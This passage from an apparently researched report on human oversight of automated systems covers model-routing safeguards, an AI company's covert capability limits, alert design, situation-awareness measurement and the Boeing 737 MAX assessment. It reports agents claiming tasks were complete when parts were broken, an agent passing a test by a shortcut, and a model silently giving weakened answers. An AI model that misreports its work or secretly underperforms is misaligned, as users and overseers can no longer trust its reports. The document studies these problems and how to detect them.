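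Some users mistook the safeguard for a defect. One thread on OpenAI's forum was titled *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*. In another, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a customer wrote that support staff had explained the safety routing. The explanation was correct, but the customer still suspected "a problem/bug which they are not aware of".

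The suspicion had some basis. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025, after complaints about the ordinary router that chose between versions of GPT-5, OpenAI said it had fixed buggy routing. Users had therefore seen a real routing fault a few weeks before they encountered a routing rule with similar symptoms. They were also right that a different model was answering and that they had not been told. Better notices would not settle whether OpenAI should override a paying customer's choice of model.

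OpenAI later made the switch visible. According to help text quoted in the "behavior regression" thread, a note under a rerouted reply reads "Used GPT-5" and explains that some sensitive conversations go to models that handle them with extra care.

A similar problem soon appeared in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In *Ask HN* (2026), a February post, a user reported that Codex had suddenly become "much slower" and felt different. After turning on the logs, the user found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of the newer GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors were sending suspected cybersecurity work to the older model, and that only a test version of one Codex program had on-screen notices so far.

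Users could not have identified the cause from slowness alone. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user found the new model itself about three times slower than its predecessor and wondered whether the servers were overloaded. The first user also reported that the switching returned even after they verified their identity, which was OpenAI's stated way to regain access. So the safeguard may have caused the change and may also have been misfiring.

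In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5, with a safeguard that users were not meant to see. When the model detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, it gave deliberately weakened answers without notifying the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and disclosed it in a 319-page document. Researchers learned of the safeguard from the document and objected within hours of the release. A user who received a weakened answer could hardly have told it from an ordinary bad one.

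Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden limit with a visible switch to another model. It explained, in a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses. A hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. That is a real drawback of openness, but secrecy gives users a reason to suspect a safeguard behind every poor answer, even though the great majority have nothing to do with one.

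Visible notices have not removed this uncertainty for all users. In *Codex Analytics shows GPT-5.4 for most turns*, a user who had set Codex to GPT-5.5 saw that the usage page listed GPT-5.4 for most of a month's 8,558 turns. The user asked whether the cause was an automatic switch, a quota or a display error.

All these cases come from people who chose to complain, so they can't show how often users mistake a safeguard for a fault. There is no controlled evidence on that question either. The experiments on permission requests tested whether people approve actions, and none of them measured whether people could tell correct blocks from real faults when shown a mixture of both.

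### When the agent's reason is wrong

An agent might report that company policy stopped it from uploading a file when the real cause was an expired password. A user who has learned to respect safeguards would accept this explanation and never renew the password. The drone and advice experiments in the previous section showed that people readily accept a plausible reason, and a language model can produce one whether or not it matches what happened.

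Among the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% doubted that agents were taking the actions they claimed. This doubt has some basis, since 41% of developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues often had agents report a task as complete when parts were missing or broken.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that asking an agent to explain why it acted is a poor substitute for a proper audit, because its explanation can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Anthropic designed its automated check on a similar principle. The check reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's commentary, so that the commentary cannot lead it to a bad decision.

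Users need the same protection. The program that enforces a rule can record which action it stopped, when, and under which rule, and the user can compare that record with the agent's account. Similarly, a label added by the surrounding software is better evidence of which model answered than what the model says when asked. The Codex user in February settled the matter with a log, but only 20% of the developers in Wu's survey said they logged or audited agents' actions.

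### Two proposals from 2026

Reading the full record is often impractical. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the system, can see clearly enough what it is doing and have enough control over it. Companies tend to provide controls, such as a pause button or an approval request, but neglect the knowledge and visibility users need to decide when to use them. Users then risk being blamed for failures they had little chance to prevent.

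Their main evidence is fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. In one test, an agent had to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then the group's, but it used a single fly to represent the group. By chance the answer fell within the permitted margin, so the test marked it correct. The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

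Passi and Singh want builders to show a few cues chosen for the task, and employers to give the people responsible for oversight time, training and authority. They also want deliberate points of friction where users can inspect or redirect the agent's work. Judging by the approval figures, such points would have to be rare, or people would click through them too. The fieldwork shows convincingly how a good result can hide a failure, but does not test whether these remedies would reveal more failures.

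Greg Search, a US Air Force test pilot, worries about the opposite problem, unwarranted distrust. Search was the first Air Force pilot to operate the YFQ-42A, a drone designed to work with crewed fighters. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, published by the defence outlet War on the Rocks, Search (2026) writes that test pilots learn to treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction. But software that finds its own solutions may do something unexpected that is also right, and existing guidance doesn't teach operators to distinguish this from a malfunction.

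Search gives an example similar to the barn drone, in which an aircraft is patrolling an area when one corner becomes unavailable. A human pilot would easily adjust the route, but the agent might cut across the corner to cover more ground instead of following the new boundary. Search proposes an "agent manual", shared across aircraft types, that would give operators a common way to judge such behaviour. It would rate tasks by how hard they are for the agent and use simulators to estimate how reliably the agent performs each one. It would also account for how much attention the operator can spare, since a fighter pilot in an intercept may be able to send an instruction only once every five minutes.

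The proposal is untested, and Search's own experience shows its risk. On the first live flight with this control software, the agent, which had to stay inside an area on the map, made an inappropriate turn. Search took over and sent the aircraft on a pre-planned heading to reduce the chance of a collision. An operator trained to welcome surprises might have waited longer. That operator could learn from reliability estimates how often the agent gets such turns right, but would still need some sign of why the aircraft was turning to judge the turn in progress.

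## How to test whether a warning is noticed and understood

Most remedies for missed warnings, including Search's agent manual and the traffic light proposed after Cardigan Bay, have not yet been properly tested. Researchers need to measure each step between the display and the operator's action separately, because a test that recorded only whether operators obeyed would not show which step had failed.

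| Step | Measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The machine shows the warning | A recording of the operator's own screen and sound | A log from the drone shows only that it sent the message |
| The operator notices it | Eye tracking, response time, questions straight after the event | People can look without seeing, and a question can prompt its own answer |
| The operator understands it | Questions during a freeze (SAGAT), questions without a freeze (SPAM), comprehension tests | Questions draw attention to their subject |
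| The operator believes it | An estimate of how likely a fault is, stated reasons | People may work out their reasons afterwards |
| The operator acts on it | Choices and overrides | The same action can follow from opposite beliefs |

A screen recording would have revealed the missing alerts in the first run at Cardigan Bay.

### Noticing

An eye tracker gives its clearest evidence when someone never looks at a warning, as with the nine Toulouse operators who ignored the battery display for 50 seconds. If someone does look at a warning, that is much weaker evidence that they noticed or understood it. Mumaw and Billman cite the Spanair 5022 accident, in which a visual check before take-off failed to reveal that the flaps were wrongly set. A pilot's eyes may also rest on a display while the pilot is interpreting a complicated radio message. Eye tracking can also miss things people do notice,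 such as a moving speed scale at the edge of their vision.

When researchers use eye-tracking data, they have to count looks at the display in the seconds after an alert appears, because the share of a flight that someone spends looking at the display does not show whether they looked at it then. The gaps between looks also matter, since an operator who regularly goes 30 seconds without checking the policy panel will often miss an alert that disappears after 10 seconds.

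Response time runs from the start of the alert to the operator's first action, so it includes reading and deciding as well as noticing. NASA lists other delays separately in its breakdown of responses to cockpit alerts, including the time the system takes to generate the alert and the time the equipment takes to change state. A fast response is not always a good sign, since a doctor can dismiss a drug warning without reading it, and a slow one may come from an operator who noticed the message at once but checked the map before acting.

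Asking people straight after the event takes little effort, but they may forget details or work out from the outcome what the warning must have been. Asking "Did you see the airspace warning?" also reveals that there was one, and some operators will say yes to avoid looking careless. It is better to ask "What happened in the last minute?" first and then ask about particular alerts, including one that never appeared. Operators who claim to have seen that one are guessing or misremembering.

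After such questions, operators expect another surprise. Each person can therefore provide only one measurement of a real surprise, which makes these studies expensive.

### Understanding

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what operators know during a task. The experimenter stops the simulation at an unpredictable moment, hides the displays and asks questions with right answers. For the barn drone, these might be "What mode is the drone in?", "Why has it stopped?" and "What will it do if you press 'resume'?"

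The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the displays visible. The experimenter asks one question at a time and records the answer and the response time. An operator who cannot recall the drone's mode but finds it on the screen in two seconds scores well. That seems fair if the mode will also be displayed in real use.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, favours SAGAT as current best practice. When researchers expected a difference in awareness between two conditions, SAGAT detected one in 85.5% of 152 studies, compared with 64% for SPAM. Both figures come from an analysis by Mica Endsley, who devised SAGAT, and they measure sensitivity only if the expected differences were real.

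Reviewers disagree about which method disrupts the task more. In Endsley's analysis, none of 11 studies found that SAGAT's freezes harmed performance, while six of 15 found that SPAM's questions harmed performance or affected workload. Other reviewers consider the freezes intrusive. SPAM also lets people postpone a question until they are less busy, so it may not detect a loss of understanding at the busiest moments, when policy alerts are easiest to overlook.

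Questioning operators during a mission can change what they notice, because an operator who has just answered a question about airspace limits will probably watch those limits more closely. Researchers can reduce this effect by asking about the battery, target and weather during the mission and saving all policy questions until after the surprise.

In a comprehension test, the researcher shows people the alert outside a mission and asks what it means and what they would do. Twenty operators would probably be enough to reveal that some people take "GEO LIMIT: HOLD" for a lost satellite signal. Open-ended questions are better than multiple choice, which lets people recognise an explanation they could not have produced. A pass shows only that people understand the words when they have nothing else to do. But an alert that confuses them in this test is unlikely to work better in flight, so it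 makes sense to run the test first.

Operators can also rate their own awareness, but according to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, most studies found no significant link between people's ratings on the most popular self-rating scale and their scores on questions with right answers. People may be rating their confidence instead.

### Belief and action

To test understanding and belief separately, a researcher can show an operator a message that says the drone has no fault, ask what the message means, and then ask, "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that the drone has a fault?" An operator who explains the message correctly but answers 80 has understood it without believing it.

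Actions are harder to interpret. An operator who waits at the boundary may have accepted the explanation or may not know what to do. One who overrides the limit may not believe the warning, or may have decided that the task is worth the risk, like the Toulouse participant who drove on knowing that the battery was low. Researchers can learn more from actions when the simulator offers several, such as planning a new route, asking the controller for permission, checking the drone's position, overriding the limit and reporting a fault.

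Researchers can ask operators for their reasons, but people readily form theories that they cannot check. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 drivers of partly automated cars about times when the car had not behaved as they expected. One had concluded that the car would not "avoid anything that does not look like a cone". Another suspected that the software stopped working on empty roads because it needed more to look at. Such answers are good evidence of what a driver believes when interviewed, but weaker evidence of what the driver was thinking when the car did something odd.

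### How drivers' behaviour can mislead

Some cars now offer two kinds of automation. In assisted driving, the car helps with steering and speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. In automated driving, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver may do something else. A driver who confuses the two may stop watching the road while the car still needs supervision.

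Researchers often treat suitable behaviour as a sign that the driver knows which mode the car is in, and unsuitable behaviour as a sign of mode confusion. Plum and Shi criticise this in *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (2025), using the example of a driver who answers a text message in assisted mode. The driver may believe that the car is in automated mode, or may know the mode and decide to text anyway. A confused driver may also behave suitably by luck or because the car's display nudges them into it.

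Suppose 80 of 100 drivers know they are in assisted mode, and 20 of those 80 text anyway. The other 20 drivers are confused about the mode, and 10 of them text. An observer sees 30 drivers texting, but only 10 of them are confused, so a clearer mode display would leave most of the texting unchanged. The observer also misses the 10 confused drivers who are watching the road.

How drivers behave may also conflict with how they feel. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, asked 24 people to supervise a simulated car that steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They could have misjudged how drivers felt if they had measured only reaction times, or mistaken confidence for safety if they had used only ratings.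 A failure occurred in all eight automated runs, so the later failures can hardly have surprised the drivers.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), an analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate link between situation awareness and performance, so good performance does not prove that an operator was aware. Plum and Shi therefore recommend combining several measures. Longer studies of everyday use would also help. In *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (2021), Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues analysed 103 publications and found that most of the studies took place in simulators or laboratories, with only one long-term study of everyday use, which followed Tesla drivers for six months.

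### Sensitivity and bias

Like the experiments on explanations, a test must include real faults as well as correct stops. Otherwise, an operator who trusts the drone completely would score 100%.

Signal detection theory describes the results of such a test with two numbers. Sensitivity is the ability to tell faults from correct stops, and bias is the general tendency to report or not report a fault. To calculate them, a researcher needs the hit rate *H*, which is the share of real faults that operators report as faults, and the false-alarm rate *F*, which is the share of correct stops that they report as faults:

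sensitivity *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

bias *c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A *d′* of 0 means operators cannot tell when there is a fault from when there isn't. A positive *c* means they are reluctant to report a fault.

In this invented example, operators judge 100 real faults and 100 correct stops under each of three conditions.

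| Condition | Real faults reported as faults | Correct stops reported as faults | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original alert | 84 | 50 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Original alert, after a talk on trusting the drone | 50 | 16 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Alert with a map that operators can check against the camera | 84 | 16 | 2 | 0 |

The talk and the map both reduce wrongly reported stops from 50 to 16, so a test without real faults would show no difference between them. But after the talk, operators also miss 50 real faults instead of 16. The talk has changed only their bias, while the map has made them better at telling faults from correct stops.

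The same distinction between bias and sensitivity applies to alert software. Raising the threshold of an air traffic conflict alert changes its bias, while correcting the position data in the West African system would improve that system's sensitivity.

People's sensitivity can be low. In one of the experiments on AI advice described earlier, people switched to the AI's suggestion 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. If switching counts as judging the AI to be right, their *d′* was only about 0.36.

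These formulas assume two bell curves of equal width. They also fail when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Analysts often avoid this by adding half a case to each count. When each person meets only one surprise, researchers can calculate *d′* only for the whole group, and the result tends to be too low if some operators are much more suspicious than others.

### What small samples can show

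Nine of the 13 operators (69%) in the first Toulouse experiment missed the low-battery warning. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) is about 42% to 87%. The warning was clearly inadequate, but the share of similar operators who would miss it could plausibly be anywhere from under half to a great majority.

In the second experiment, eight of the 12 people with the ordinary display kept driving, compared with one of the 11 who received the countermeasure. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this unlikely. There are 817,190 ways to choose which nine of the 23 people keep driving. Of these, 5,445 put eight in the ordinary-display group and one in the countermeasure group, and another 2,255 produce less likely splits in either direction. The *p* value is therefore 7,700/817,190, or about 0.009.

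Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference. But the test does not show how large the true difference is, and it assumes random assignment, which the published accounts leave in some doubt.

Showing that operators rarely miss an alert takes many participants. If 5% of operators would miss it, the chance that 59 operators would all notice it is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. A test in which all 59 notice the alert therefore shows with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. With 58 people, the chance is 5.1%, slightly too high for that level of confidence. If all 13 people in a study the size of the Toulouse experiment noticed the warning, the true miss rate could still be about 20%.

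Requiring no misses can also fail a good design. An alert with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of passing. A larger test can allow a few misses and still support the same conclusion.

| Misses allowed | Operators needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Chance that an alert with a 1% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

These calculations require independent trials. One operator noticing the alert 59 times is not equivalent to 59 operators each noticing it once, because after the first time the operator knows what to look for.

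### What Boeing assumed about 737 MAX pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after pilots responded to a failure differently from how Boeing had assumed they would. The automation was acting on a false sensor reading, so the crews had good reason to distrust it. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares Boeing's assumptions with what happened on the flights.

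The software involved was MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). Boeing added it because the MAX's new engines tended to push the nose up when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was already high. If a sensor's reading of this angle was too high during manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down. A pilot could reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds later.

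When Boeing assessed the hazard of MCAS activating when it should not, it followed FAA guidance and assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the ordinary controls and immediately trim away the extra force. It also assumed that they would follow any memorised procedure that applied. Partly because of these assumptions, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

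Boeing used pilots in a simulator to assess the hazard, but it triggered the stabiliser movement directly instead of simulating a false sensor reading. Those pilots therefore had a much simpler problem than the airline crews.

| | Boeing's simulator tests | The accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The experimenters moved the stabiliser | One sensor gave a falsely high angle |
| Signs of the stabiliser moving | A turning trim wheel, heavier controls and a falling nose | The same kind of movement, which returned after pilots corrected it |
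| Other warnings from the same cause | None | A shaking control column that warns of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed |

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they only partly corrected.

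A different crew had survived the same failure in the same aircraft on its previous flight. They noticed the automatic trimming after it had pushed the nose down several times, and the captain switched off the electric trim. He switched it back on, the problem returned, and he switched it off for good. Boeing had assumed that crews would find the right action immediately, but this crew took longer.

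Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a false reading and told pilots to leave the electric trim off for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the nose was already too far down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The recorder showed brief electric trim commands about 32 seconds before impact, suggesting that the switches were on again. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

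The Ethiopian crew used the switches, which suggests they had recognised at least part of the problem. A test that scored only recognition would have counted this as a success, although the crew still had to regain control of the aircraft.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. Regulations already required that crews be able to detect and understand alerts that appeared together, and FAA (2013) guidance called for evaluating alerts singly and in combination. The gap was in the safety assessment, which accepted an assumption about pilots without reproducing everything they would face in a failure.

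The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It asked the FAA to have Boeing and other manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and change designs, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It also asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators, develop methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond, and require manufacturers to use those methods. The board called for standards for cockpit tools that help crews see which problem matters most, and a requirement to install those tools.

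Under a December 2021 FAA policy, airline pilots join test pilots in evaluations that set training requirements (Flying, *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*). Including airline pilots matters because a test pilot may recognise a failure that would confuse an ordinary crew. The FAA (2022) also promised to evaluate its rules and standards on how people interact with aircraft systems.

In August 2024 the FAA revised its rules on safety assessments for new airliner designs. *System Safety Assessments* (2024) lists recommendations from 1999, 2002 and 2014 among those it addresses, but none of the seven from 2019. The accompanying advisory circular, *AC 25.1309-1B*, includes sections on justifying assumptions and on flight crew action, but manufacturers may use other methods to comply.

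The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a structured way to check assumptions about crews, including how they recognise and diagnose a failure, according to FlightGlobal. Separate EASA guidance covers cases where crews in service behave differently than the manufacturer assumed. GAMA, a trade association of aircraft manufacturers, lists industry guides to predicting crew errors and to choosing representative pilots for tests on its *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* page. The guide to choosing pilots is from December 2025.

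Sherry (2025) argues that certification tests are still out of date. Regulators developed the criteria in the 1960s, when operators told the automation what to do. Operators now mostly monitor it and step in when something goes wrong.

### A study design for a drone policy alert

A manufacturer might want to replace the barn drone's grey text with the spoken message and lasting label described earlier, and add a map of the closed strip that operators can compare with the camera picture. A study of the new alert has to show that operators notice and understand it, and that it does not lead them to accept a real fault.

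The study needs 186 working drone operators with varied experience and normal training, none of whom helped develop the system. The researchers randomly assign them to four groups.

| | The drone stops correctly at the closed strip | The drone stops in the wrong place because of a false position reading |
|---|---|---|
| New alert | 62 operators | 62 operators |
| Grey text | 31 operators | 31 operators |

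In the fault condition, the drone stops 500 metres too early and gives the same explanation, but the camera shows a road junction where the map shows none. The researchers create the fault by feeding the simulator a false position rather than just stopping the drone, so that every other alert the fault would cause also appears. Boeing's tests left out the other alerts that a real fault would have caused.

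**Surprise event.** Each operator flies one simulated mission with one surprise: the automation stops after about 20 minutes of ordinary searching, with routine messages about wind and satellite reception. At that point, the target is almost in view for half of each group (or as near as possible) and still far away for the others. This helps separate the effect of the alert from reluctance to give up a nearly finished task.

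**Measures.** For 60 seconds after the stop, the researchers record the screen, the operator's gaze, speech and actions. They then freeze the simulation, hide the displays and ask questions in a fixed order:

1. What is the drone doing, and why?
2. What would make it continue?
3. How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that the drone has a fault?
4. What did you see or hear that led you to this view?
5. Which of these alerts appeared? (The list includes one that did not.)

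The combined answers and recordings show where the alert failed, which the score sheets at Cardigan Bay could not do.

| Result after a correct stop | Most likely problem |
|---|---|
| The operator does not mention the alert or respond to it | The operator did not notice it |
| The operator mentions it but cannot explain the stop | The operator did not understand it |
| The operator explains it but thinks a fault is likely | The operator did not believe it |
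| The operator explains and believes it but overrides the limit | The operator disagreed with the rule |

The eye tracker can help distinguish operators who did not notice the alert because they never looked at it from those who looked without taking it in. Researchers should check beforehand that each operator can hear the spoken part of the alert over the simulator's normal noise.

Before the full study, the manufacturer should run a comprehension test and a small trial with other operators. Eight people are enough to expose an alert that half of operators miss, because the chance that all eight would notice it is 1 in 256. The full study has to be much larger to show that failures are rare, but it tests only how operators respond the first time they see the alert. To measure alert fatigue, the manufacturer would have to keep recording stops and operators' responses during months of normal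 use.

The researchers set the pass criterion before the study begins. Operators count as noticing the alert if they describe it unprompted in their first answers or respond to it within 60 seconds. For the new alert to pass, at most two of the 124 operators who receive it can miss it, which would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%.

At least 56 of the 62 operators in each new-alert group must also identify the cause of the stop correctly, which would show with 95% confidence that more than 80% of similar operators could do so in that situation. Comparing these groups with the grey-text groups shows how much of any success comes from the new design. An alert fails if all 62 operators in one new-alert group accept the correct stop but 30 of the 62 in the other accept the stop caused by a false position.
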